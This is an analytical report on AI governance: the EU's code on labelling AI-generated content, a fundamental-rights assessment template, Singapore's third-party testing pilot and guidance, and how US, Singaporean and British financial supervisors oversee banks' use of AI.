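Lawyers noted that the first draft created no new legal obligations (Fishley, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*) but called it demanding and technically prescriptive (E+H, *From “label your deepfakes” to a full content provenance and governance framework*). Revisions made the code less demanding, but the final text came out only 53 days before the duties began on 2 August 2026, leaving companies little time to prepare. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add marks. Deployers got no extra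 time to label new content, although adding an icon is much easier than building a watermark.

The weaker wording on watermarks in models matters most to small suppliers. A firm that sells a video tool can add a watermark after the model has made the video, but it may be unable to change how the model generates it. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues described industry shifting requirements from model developers to deployers, and the weaker wording has a similar effect. There is a good legal reason for it, because Article 50 binds the providers of systems and a code could hardly extend that duty to others. Developers still have a commercial reason to supply watermarks, because their business customers now need them.

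### Who signed the code

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission (2026). By 18 November, 266 had signed: 103 signed Section 1 and 219 signed Section 2, so 56 signed both. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the section for providers. Meta did too, although it had refused to sign the other code. Amazon and xAI were not on the list. The deployers that signed include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites. Seven local offices of the advertising agency McCann signed separately, so the total somewhat overstates how widely deployers have adopted the code.

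A signatory must accept every commitment in a section. In return, it can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance throughout the EU, because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate. Companies that don't sign face the same burdens as those that don't sign the code for model developers, except that they answer to national authorities. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), they may also have to compare their methods with the code.

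A company that signs the code promises to follow it, but does not have to prove that its marks or labels work. A senior executive signs by sending in a form, and the company can later withdraw. Following the code is also not conclusive evidence of compliance. But outsiders can check this code more easily than a developer's safety framework. A researcher can make a video with a signatory's tool, compress and crop it, and see whether the detector still recognises it. The grace period for older systems ended only in December 2026, so it is too early to judge the code by such tests.

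### A questionnaire for deployers to test

In November 2026 the Commission invited deployers to try out another document before they have to use it. Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers of "high-risk" systems, which the Act lists by use, to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using them. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain financial uses, such as credit scoring (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 27*). A system that ranks emergency patients by urgency would count as high-risk, but a clinic's booking assistant normally would not.

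The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom the system may affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights found that many developers, sellers and users of AI in high-risk areas don't know how to assess such risks systematically (FRA, 2025).

The AI Office therefore drafted a template with the agency's help. Uuk reports that deployers had until 4 December to volunteer to test it, and that anyone may comment until 15 January 2027. The duty begins on 2 December 2027, so the AI Office has nearly a year to correct questions that deployers misunderstand or cannot answer. The template matters more to deployers than the labelling code does, because they will have to use the final version and send the results to the authorities.

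The trial can show whether the questions are clear, but a form can be easy to complete because it asks too little. The volunteers are the organisations that will use the systems, so they have an interest in a short questionnaire. People whose loans or benefits depend on the systems can comment on the draft but have no comparable part in testing it. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, had already criticised the article for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and called for active participation in the assessments. A template can prompt deployers to consult the people affected, but only a change in the law could extend the duty to deployers that Article 27 leaves out.

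## Singapore's tests of deployed AI applications

In 2025, Singapore persuaded companies to let outsiders test AI applications that most of them already used, and then wrote guidance based partly on what the testers learned. The EU, by contrast, drafted its questionnaire before inviting deployers to try it. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's media and technology regulator, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025. MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, a digital ministry notice, lists shaping future testing standards and growing the market for third-party testing among the pilot's aims.

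### How the pilot worked

The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a pilot in which 17 deployers worked with 16 specialist testing firms. Some deployers found their own tester, and the Foundation matched the others with one. About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including the United States, Germany and Hong Kong. They covered ten industries, including banking, health care and technology.

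Each application had to use at least one large language model and be live or about to go live. The tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed the application, and had to test the whole application, not just the model. Sixteen of the 17 applications were live, seven of them only in beta or for selected users. Twelve served the deployer's own staff and five served outsiders. A person reviewed the output as part of the normal workflow in 12 of the 17.

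Each deployer named the risks that worried it most, and the testers examined some of them. IMDA and the Foundation wanted to know how deployers thought about risk, how testers designed the tests and what went wrong along the way, but they did not ask to see the results. Not having to share results probably made companies more willing to join, since a hospital, for example, has little reason to show a government body its product's failures. It also meant that the officials who later wrote guidance knew which methods were practical but not necessarily which found the most faults.

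### A hospital's summaries of colonoscopy reports

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital, built an application that reads free-text colonoscopy reports and the laboratory reports on the tissue samples. The application extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of the polyps, and recommends when the patient should return, following American clinical guidelines. The hospital hoped to use it widely without a person checking every summary. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the hospital feared that a wrong fact or a departure from the guidelines could compromise a patient's care and expose it to legal claims.

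The hospital already scored its summaries with a popular open-source metric, but doubted that the score matched expert judgement. A general metric like this may give every claim in a report equal weight. A summary whose only error is the number of polyps would then score well, although that error could make the recommendation wrong.

SoftServe, a consulting company, tested the steps separately on about 100 anonymised historical reports, for which medical experts had supplied the correct answers. It compared the eight extracted facts and the application's recommendation with the experts' answers. It also wrote the guidelines as ordinary computer code, which let it check whether each recommendation followed from the facts. The work took about 30 hours.

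The scores are confidential, but the hospital and SoftServe shared some observations. Sometimes the application gave the right recommendation even though it had extracted a fact wrongly, a weakness that a test of recommendations alone would have missed. This can happen when several findings lead to the same recommendation. Suppose that either a large polyp or a high number of polyps calls for an early return, and a patient has both. The application could miscount the polyps and still recommend the right date because it identified the large one. If it made the same mistake with a patient who had many small polyps, it might recommend the wrong date.

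SoftServe also found that its own code did not cover some unusual cases, so a mismatch did not always mean that the application was wrong. It observed that extracting facts one at a time appeared much more accurate than extracting all eight at once, but this result is hard to interpret because the case study describes the one-at-a-time facts as the experts' answers. If so, those facts were being compared with themselves, and the result does not show that extracting facts one at a time is more accurate.

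To allow the testing, the hospital changed its instructions to the model so that it would give the facts in a fixed format that software could compare. The hospital is not known to have changed anything in response to the results. SoftServe suggested that the application quote the passage behind each fact, so that a doctor can check it quickly, and send cases to a person when its confidence is low.

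The sample was also too small for the hospital's goal. Even if the application had made no mistakes on 100 reports, its true error rate could have been up to about 3 per cent, at a 95 per cent confidence level. An error-free test of 1,000 reports, the number SoftServe mentioned for a future test, would lower that limit to about 0.3 per cent.

### An assistant for money-laundering investigators

Tookitaki sells software that helps financial institutions detect money laundering. Its assistant, FinMate, turns the data behind an alert into a narrative for the investigator's file and includes a chatbot that answers the investigator's questions. Tookitaki counted as a deployer in the pilot, though it would be a provider under EU law.

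The AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) describes two main concerns. A false or missing fact could lead an investigator to the wrong decision or cause the institution to breach its regulations. An employee could also misuse the chatbot, for example to look up another customer's personal details or learn how to get alerts closed automatically.

Tookitaki had no client data to share, so the testing firm Resaro used invented cases. For the narratives, it used 400 samples: 200 in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 that it deliberately corrupted with missing values, typing errors or impossible entries such as negative ages. For the chatbot, it used 300 questions, including some that broke the rules.

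Resaro measured the narratives by precision and recall. Precision is the share of stated facts that are correct, and recall is the share of the alert's facts that the narrative includes correctly. Suppose an alert contains ten facts and FinMate's narrative includes eight, six of them correctly. Its precision is 75 per cent and its recall is 60 per cent. An investigator needs both, because an accurate narrative can still omit the suspicious payment. To test for misuse, Resaro checked whether the chatbot refused improper requests.

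Finding the facts in FinMate's answers was the difficult step. Resaro used a language model to extract them, then compared them with the correct values using fixed rules and a text-similarity measure. The answers had no consistent structure, so Resaro had to write custom software to read them. If that software missed a fact, FinMate could lose a point for something it had stated correctly.

Neither company published the scores. Resaro wrote in *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* that its testing had helped confirm that FinMate's controls were "airtight". A test of 300 questions is too small to establish that. Even if every question had been an attempt at misuse and FinMate had refused them all, up to 1 per cent of such attempts might still succeed. Tookitaki's chief executive, Abhishek Chatterjee, said the work had improved the company's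 testing practices and made the product more resilient, but he named no specific repair. The lessons from the case include giving the model clearer instructions on handling odd data and giving testers better logs.

### Choosing what to test

Resaro found that the same language model could pass or fail a test for invented facts depending on the application's instructions and subject matter. Each deployer therefore needed tests chosen for its own application.

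Published lists of AI risks are long, and deployers struggled to decide which risks applied to them. Some started from a full list and rated each risk for their own product. Others started with what would matter most to them and the people affected, and ignored the official frameworks at first. The AI Verify Foundation found that the second approach was often faster, but a company that answers to a regulator may need to justify the risks it left out.

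Companies chose different measures for different products. Mind Interview, whose software screens job candidates, compared outcomes by sex and race. Fourtitude, which sells a customer service chatbot to public bodies in Malaysia, was concerned about offending religious and racial sensitivities. Changi Airport measured how often its chatbot refused questions that it should have answered. This is an important check on safety scores, because a chatbot that refuses every question would score as safe but wouldn't help travellers.

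Even a standard measure can be defined in more than one way. "Faithfulness" may mean that the source documents support an answer, or only that they don't contradict it. If the booking assistant tells patients that the clinic has free parking, but the source documents never mention parking, the answer is faithful only under the second definition.

Average scores can also mislead. AIDX Tech tested a public health chatbot built by Synapxe, Singapore's national health technology agency, and graded its replies to inappropriate requests from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (a refusal that steers the user to safe advice). The AI Verify Foundation's *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant* (2025) warns that an average of 4.9 could still hide critical risks. With 500 equally weighted replies, the average would still be 4.9 if twelve scored 1 and the rest scored 5. A deployer should also set a limit on the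 worst replies.

### Making realistic test data

Finding or creating suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported in 13 of the 17 cases. Testers used four kinds of data and often combined them.

| Kind of test data | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated unusual requests from ordinary users | 10 | Guardrails AI invented types of traveller and generated questions for Changi Airport's chatbot |
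| Data specific to the application | 9 | SoftServe used the hospital's old reports |
| Attacks | 7 | Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's chatbot reveal confidential designs |
| Ready-made benchmarks | 5 | Parasoft checked code that an assistant had rewritten against standard security rules |

Benchmarks worked for general problems such as toxic language, but no benchmark could contain the right answers to questions about one company's internal documents. AIDX Tech also found that artificial attacks often did not resemble what real users write.

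Confidentiality severely limited some tests. The Singaporean bank UOB could not give its tester, PwC, the real questions staff asked an internal chatbot or the answers its experts had approved. PwC wrote substitute questions about ten public documents, and the bank ran them in an isolated copy of the system. The AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025) acknowledges that the results were only a proxy for the performance of the tool employees use.

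Most testers used a few hundred cases, which is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If failures occur independently, it takes about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 times. In a guest article in the main report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI estimated that about 10,000 prompts would be enough, but that many give only a 63 per cent chance. Automated tests can reach such numbers, as two testers in the pilot did, but medical experts can't write and grade that many cases.

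### Looking inside the application

An application usually passes information through several steps, so testers may not be able to tell from its final answer where an error began. If the booking assistant offers a patient the wrong day, for example, the model may have misunderstood the request, or the software may have read an outdated calendar. Testers who can see each step can tell which one to repair.

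Access to an application's intermediate steps also helps attackers, and so helps testers who imitate them. CheckMate's service uses a chain of AI components to check suspicious messages for scams. Advai, which tested the service, refined its attacks after learning how each component passed its work to the next. In four of the 17 cases, however, the testers lacked detailed records of the intermediate steps. Tookitaki's case study recommends designing for testing from the start, because adding such records to a finished product is harder than planning for them.

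### Using one model to grade another

Testers had a language model grade some of the output in 13 or 14 of the 17 cases (the main report's table and text give different counts). They did this because fixed rules can check a date or an amount but not whether an email sounds like a promise of profit, and a human expert can't make that judgment thousands of times.

PwC tested an application for Standard Chartered that drafts emails to wealthy clients for the bank's relationship managers. The bank worried that drafts would contain wrong figures or language that its compliance rules forbid. It supplied 20 invented client profiles, and the two companies created more. PwC turned the bank's instructions into a checklist and had a model decide whether each draft met each item. Human experts graded some of the drafts the same way so that PwC could see whether the model agreed with them. The AI Verify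 Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025) does not give the rate of agreement, which another bank would need before relying on the method.

The grading model can make mistakes without anyone noticing. Its judgement depends heavily on the wording of its instructions, and its output may not show why it failed a draft. It may also favour text from a related model, although PwC had not seen this in its own work. In the UOB test, the grader searched the source document for passages relevant to each claim in an answer, and counted the claim as invented if it found none. A search that missed relevant passages would therefore make the chatbot look worse than it was.

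Testers reduced these problems by having experts grade a sample and adjusting the grader until its grades matched theirs. Experts should also record their reasons, because testers learn little about what to correct from a "fail" alone. This work takes more of the experts' time than deployers expected. Simpler checks are safer where they are possible. In the hospital's test, for example, ordinary code compared the facts.

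### Evidence from volunteers

The pilot showed that outsiders can test real applications, usually with modest effort. Many cases took 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. The tests at the two banks took about 600 hours each, and Standard Chartered and PwC also spent considerable time on contracts and internal reviews before starting. A small supplier of clinic software could perhaps manage a test like the hospital's, which took 30 hours, but not one as large as the banks'.

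These tests are a much weaker basis for claims about safety. The companies volunteered, so any that expected embarrassing results could stay away. Deployers and testers decided what to publish, and the testers were also advertising their services. The case studies on the hospital, Tookitaki, Synapxe and the two banks give no scores and describe no faults that the deployers fixed because of the results. The American government's test of ChatGPT Agent, in which officials found two flaws that OpenAI then repaired, is better evidence that testing leads to repairs. To show that testing reduces harm, Changi General Hospital could publish its application's error rate on new reports before and after a repair, then track how many patients received the wrong return date.

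In July 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, which OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes. The Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists 13 cases for 2026, including a chatbot for children and a hiring agent. Three pilot participants, Changi General Hospital, Fourtitude and the technology company NCS, each returned with a different application and tester, which is some evidence that participants found the pilot useful.

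Participants also asked for common standards, so that two testers would reach the same result on the same system. They asked for testing firms to be accredited, which would help deployers that cannot tell a good tester from a bad one. Accreditation would also favour the firms already in the market, especially if they helped write the criteria. The pilot brought together deployers and testers, but patients, bank customers and job applicants had no comparable role in deciding which risks mattered.

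### The starter kit

IMDA used the pilot as one source for voluntary guidelines on testing applications. The draft guidelines covered four risks, which the AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* list as hallucination (invented facts), undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. In the clinic, the assistant might invent an appointment, give advice on doses, reveal another patient's name, or cancel bookings in response to a message designed to trick it.

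Companies could comment on the draft until 25 June 2025. IMDA received feedback from more than 60 companies, held workshops with industry, and drew on Singapore's cybersecurity and government technology agencies, which test AI for other public bodies. The latest known version, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (Version 1.0, January 2026), covers five risks, up from four in the draft. Companies' comments may have prompted the addition, but the cause is uncertain because there were so many contributors.

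Under the kit's process, the deployer first identifies the risks that apply to its product and decides how much testing they justify, according to *How should evaluators test ai systems as opposed to models*, an adaptation by Singapore's AI safety institute. IMDA then offers methods for choosing or designing the tests. The process reflects the pilot's lesson that a hospital and an airport need different tests, but it leaves the deployer to decide what result is good enough. A company can therefore follow the process, testing for all five risks, and still release a mediocre product. The guidelines are voluntary, so IMDA cannot penalise a company for ignoring them, though a bank must also satisfy Singapore's financial regulator.

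### The framework for AI agents

In January 2026, IMDA published separate guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. IMDA asks deployers to assess and limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable for it, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. For the booking assistant, this could mean blocking its access to medical records, requiring a receptionist's approval before it cancels several appointments, and testing both limits before launch.

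Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains that a deployer should tell some users about the agent and its limits and give them a person to contact, while other users mainly need training. In the clinic, patients would need the information and the contact, and receptionists would mainly need training.

IMDA invited comments and case studies from the start and promised to credit contributors in later versions. The latest known text of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is Version 1.5, published on 20 May and updated on 5 June. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that it incorporates industry feedback and adds best practices and real examples. These cover systems of several agents, agents bought from other companies, and automation bias, which is people's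 tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Public credit mainly encourages companies to contribute examples that make them look competent.

The pilot could provide little of the evidence for this guidance, since only three of its 17 applications used a model to direct an agent's steps. Automation bias is relevant to most of them, however, because UOB's chatbot and eleven other applications had a person in the workflow. UOB's test left out bias in the chatbot's answers, partly because employees review the output before using it. If reviewers approve nearly everything they see, that review offers less protection than it appears to. A tester could measure this by adding known errors to the output and counting how many the reviewers catch.

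## Bank supervisors and the banks that use AI

Standard Chartered and UOB joined Singapore's pilot voluntarily, but a bank's supervisor can examine its AI without its consent. Supervisors visit banks regularly, read confidential documents, and can order a bank to correct problems they find. Most banks are deployers, because they buy much of their AI from other companies. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks, including the largest. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervise other banks jointly with state agencies.

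### Model risk management

Banks have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to flag payments that look like money laundering. A faulty model can cost a bank a lot of money before anyone notices, so in 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on model risk management. The FDIC adopted it in 2017.

Under this practice, a bank keeps an inventory of its models that records what each is for and who is responsible for it. People other than the model's developers then validate it by checking whether its theory, data and assumptions make sense and comparing its predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 200 of 10,000 borrowers would default and 400 did, the validators would report that it had underestimated defaults by half, and the bank would fix the model or lend more cautiously. The bank also monitors each model in use, because one that was accurate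 when jobs were plentiful may become inaccurate in a recession.

The OCC later warned banks not to fixate on whether a tool counts as a model. IBM's *The evolution of OCC expectations for model risk management* gives the example of a clustering algorithm. A bank may not class the algorithm as a model, but it can do real damage if the bank uses it to rate customers' risk.

In April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, cites supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They left out generative and agentic AI, which they called novel and rapidly evolving.

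The older method works poorly for such systems, especially when a vendor owns them. Validators can read the code and data of a credit model that their own bank built. They usually can't see the weights or training data of a vendor's language model, so they can test only its outputs. Banks already had this problem with purchased credit scores, whose formulas are secret. But a credit score is a prediction, and the bank can compare it with its own borrowers' defaults a year or two later. No later event shows whether a chatbot explained an overdraft fee correctly. Somebody has to judge the explanation, and in Singapore's pilot this took more of the experts' time than deployers had expected.

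A validation can also go out of date without the bank knowing. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that one round of validation may not be enough if a system's outputs vary or a third party modifies the model. If a bank tests an assistant in March and the developer replaces the underlying model in April, the March results describe a product the bank no longer uses, and the bank won't know to retest unless it learns of the change.

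### What the OCC's examiners may ask

Bank examiners began asking about AI systems before they had guidance on them. By June 2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The agencies also asked about vendors, subcontractors and "kill switches". Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October, regulators also wanted to know whether banks used Chinese technology and could track and audit AI agents' decisions.

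On 4 November the OCC published a framework for its examiners and announced it in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework covers 16 topics under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

Suppose a bank buys an agent that answers customers' questions and can release payments that the fraud system has held. Under "purpose", an examiner might ask whether the bank has defined the agent's permitted actions precisely enough to test them. If the agent also starts waiving fees, the bank may treat this as a control failure even when a particular waiver was reasonable, as Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains. "Risk" covers what happens if the agent releases a fraudulent payment, and whether the bank can recover the money. "Control" includes limits on the agent's permissions and on how many payments it can release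 in an hour. The examiner might then ask who monitors the agent, whether staff could take over if the bank switched it off, and what tests and records show that these arrangements work.

The OCC ties the strength of controls to the harm that a failure could cause. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) says the OCC describes four tiers of risk but prescribes neither a scoring formula nor fixed controls for each tier. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) reports that the top tier includes instant credit decisions and payment agents that act on their own, while the bottom tier includes internal tools that never touch customer data. A simple program that can start a payment may therefore need stronger controls than a frontier model that only helps staff draft memos. This is a sensible way to classify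 applications, and it differs from the EU's computing-power threshold for models.

Examiners should also check whether human review is effective. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* explains that reviewers need the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or stop what an agent does. An employee with 20 seconds to review each payment would probably fail that test, even if the bank could show that a person had approved every one. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) suggests that records of approvals and interventions could help a bank show that its review is effective, but the same records could count against the bank if the employee never rejected anything in 10,000 payments.

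#### How the framework treats vendors

The OCC accepts that ordinary checks on a vendor may miss the risks of AI. For example, a bank might have approved a customer-service product years ago, before the vendor added an agent that can read account records. *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, in National Law Review, lists what a bank might consider in such a case: which systems and data the agent can reach, whether the bank can see what it does, who is responsible for errors that harm customers, whether the vendor must announce material changes in advance, and whether the bank can test, restrict or end the agent's use. According to the article, the OCC also raises the issue of notice of AI-related incidents.

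These questions give banks an argument in negotiations with vendors. A bank's lawyer can say that examiners may ask for a clause on model changes, which is more persuasive than saying the bank would like one. Mayer Brown therefore advises AI providers that sell to banks to pay attention to the framework, although the OCC addressed it to examiners. The argument works best for a bank that is an important customer. A community bank that buys a standard product will probably have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

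The OCC gives banks flexibility in validating AI models. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the principles of model risk management may still help, but a bank can adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its validation to the possible harm, the pace of change and its reliance on a third party's model. Banks can therefore apply these principles to models they can't inspect, but examiners will have to decide case by case how much ignorance about a vendor's model is acceptable.

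#### Legal standing

The framework is not binding. The OCC states that the framework contains no enforceable standards and that banks are not expected to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Crowell & Moring explains that departing from the framework does not by itself justify a "matter requiring attention", a formal notice that a bank must fix a problem. Banks must still follow the laws that govern their business. If a chatbot misstates an interest rate, the bank may have broken consumer protection law, just as if an employee had made the mistake.

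Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has asked the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports her warning that these policies could obstruct oversight of risks from AI. Asking banks good questions achieves little if examiners cannot make them fix the problems their answers reveal.

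State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, and their umbrella group published a separate AI guide for examiners in September 2026, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The guide contains questions, document requests and risk tiers.

#### What the industry contributed

The OCC wrote the framework with AI assistance, as Morrison Foerster notes, and is not known to have published a draft for comment. Banks influenced the work around it, however. According to ICBA's *Hood OCC seeking community bank input on AI* (2025), Rodney Hood, then acting head of the OCC, said that year that the agency wanted to develop AI guidance and tools for all banks, and the agency had asked community banks about the difficulties of adopting digital technology. In April 2026 the three agencies said they planned to issue a request for information on banks'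 use of AI. Banks also explained their practices whenever examiners asked about them. Supervisors learn more from these conversations than from public comments because examiners can ask to see the system, but consumer groups cannot see or respond to what the banks say.

Bank supervisors and banks have also worked together on a common vocabulary. Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks* describes an AI lexicon for bank managers and examiners, and a version of NIST's AI risk framework adapted to financial services. The lexicon should also help with contracts, because a bank and a vendor may otherwise mean different things by "agent" or "human review".

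The OCC plans to revise the framework regularly in response to stakeholder feedback. It also says it supports the "reasonable adoption" of AI, in line with an executive order. Promoting a technology while supervising its users raises the concern of regulatory capture. The framework's permissive wording is consistent with that concern, but also with the OCC's stated reason, that the technology and its uses are still changing.

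### The banks' proposal for vendor disclosure

In March 2026 the American Bankers Association (ABA) and the Bank Policy Institute (BPI), which represents large banks, answered CAISI's request on AI agents by asking for help with information they lack. The request drew more than 930 comments, Cybersecurity Dive reports. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026), the two groups want voluntary measures, including a "nutrition label" that gives banks a standard set of facts when they check a product, with more information where the risk or complexity is higher. They also asked for example designs and practice guides showing how to connect agents securely.

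According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides*, the proposed guides would help a bank determine which system is acting, what it is authorised to do and what records exist if something goes wrong. A label could sensibly begin with these facts. The OCC's questions about vendors suggest most of the other entries below.

| Possible entry | Layer | Why a developer or vendor might refuse |
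|---|---|---|
| Name and version of the agent and its underlying model | Baseline | A vendor may fear that the bank will buy from the model's developer directly |
| What the agent can do and which systems it can reach | Baseline | Little reason, since the bank must set these permissions |
| Which records exist and who can see them | Baseline | Detailed logs may reveal how the product works |
| Known limitations | Baseline | Competitors and plaintiffs could quote them |
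| Notice of changes to the model | Baseline | Waiting could delay an urgent security repair |
| Results of simulated attacks, such as prompt injection | Higher risk | They could show attackers what works |
| Incidents at other customers | Higher risk | Those customers expect confidentiality, and the account may be evidence in a lawsuit |
| Origin of the training data | Higher risk | It may be a trade secret or the subject of a copyright claim |

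The associations proposed "controlled sharing", which answers some of these objections. A developer could show attack results to a bank's security staff under a confidentiality agreement without publishing them. For urgent repairs, it could notify the bank as it makes the change. The objection about lawsuits is harder to answer, because a confidentiality agreement does not normally stop a court from ordering a company to hand over documents. EU law already requires developers to give some of this information to companies that build on their models, though not the results of safety evaluations.

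A nutrition label works because laboratories measure fat and sugar in standard ways and the law requires food companies to print the results. AI agents have no such standard tests, and no law requires vendors to publish the results. If vendors tested their agents with different attacks, a bank could not compare the scores, and it would still have to test the agent with its own instructions and tools. The entries on permissions, records and changes are more useful than they look, because the vendor knows these facts and the bank can check them.

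The associations' preference for voluntary guidance also weakens their proposal. It protects banks from new duties but leaves developers free to withhold the label. Large banks could still require the label before buying, and smaller banks might then receive it without negotiating. CAISI is not known to have adopted the proposal.

### Singapore's MindForge and Britain's live testing

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, began Project MindForge in 2023 with banks such as DBS and OCBC and with the developers Google Cloud and Microsoft. The group first produced a white paper that sorted the risks of generative AI into seven areas, including fairness, explainability and security. More financial firms, including insurers, joined for a second phase, which produced a handbook on managing AI risk.

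The handbook is advice on how a firm might put guidelines on AI risk management into practice. MAS separately proposed such guidelines for all financial institutions in November 2025. Breaking MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses that firm's risk. A bank therefore has more reason to read the handbook than a clinic has to read IMDA's starter kit.

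Including technology companies in the group helps banks, which can ask a supplier directly whether it could provide a certain record. It also gives suppliers a say in what banks learn to expect of them. MindForge mainly produces guidance, and no known published figures show fewer errors or less harm to customers at firms that use the guidance.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, started by looking at particular products. It proposed AI Live Testing in April 2025, and in December it named the first participants, which included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows. Firms bring an application that is nearly ready for use and discuss with the FCA how to test and monitor it with real customers. The FCA's technical partner is Advai, which also tested a scam checker in Singapore's pilot.

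Taking part doesn't exempt a firm from any rule or mean that the FCA has approved its product. The firm learns early what worries the regulator, and the regulator sees how an application behaves outside a laboratory. In Singapore's pilot, IMDA did not ask for the test results. The FCA is better placed to use what it sees, because it can later act against a firm whose product harms customers. That power might also make a nervous firm reluctant to apply. The FCA promised to share lessons from the programme, but no published error rates or measured benefits to customers are known. As in Singapore's pilot, the participants are volunteers and may not be typical.

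### Dependence on a few developers

Some people conclude from this that existing supervisors are enough. The ABA argued in October 2025 that banks already follow rules covering nearly all the risks of AI, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025). Harker (2026) similarly argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools for keeping AI systems safe.

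The argument is strong for a bank's own conduct. Examiners know the business, can inspect a particular application, and don't need a new law to object when an agent moves money without adequate controls. A general AI regulator would take years to learn banking practices such as fraud holds. But the ABA's own requests show that the argument doesn't extend to the banks' suppliers. In the same October letter, it asked policymakers to encourage voluntary standards and certification in the AI supply chain, because banks need more information from their suppliers than supervisors can get by overseeing banks.

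The difficulty grows when many banks rely on one model. Suppose a developer's update makes agents more likely to release a held payment if the customer claims a medical emergency. Criminals discover this, and fraud rises at 50 banks in the same week. Each bank sees only its own losses. The OCC examines many banks, so it could notice the pattern and press them to restrict their agents. It has no comparable authority to make the developer repair the model. If the banks all switched off their agents at once, they would need enough staff to do the work, and any that wanted another supplier would have few to choose from.

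Supervisors have some powers over banks' suppliers. In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act lets federal agencies examine certain services that other companies perform for banks. British regulators can oversee "critical third parties" once the Treasury has designated them. The EU has a similar system, and its first list, in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These powers are mainly for keeping services secure and running. Supervisors could use them to find out that a supplier has no backup data centre, but they were not designed for judging whether a developer tested a model adequately before release. They also may not cover a developer whose model reaches the bank inside another vendor's product.

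US federal agencies may soon expect less of banks on this point. They have proposed new guidance on third-party risk to replace the 2023 version, which they think banks applied too broadly. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that banks could accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical or alternatives are limited. This is realistic, because no bank can make OpenAI or Anthropic disclose its training data, but it also weakens the pressure to reduce risk where a supplier is hardest to replace. The proposal also discusses consortia, through which banks could share the cost of examining a common supplier. Comments closed on 16 November 2026.

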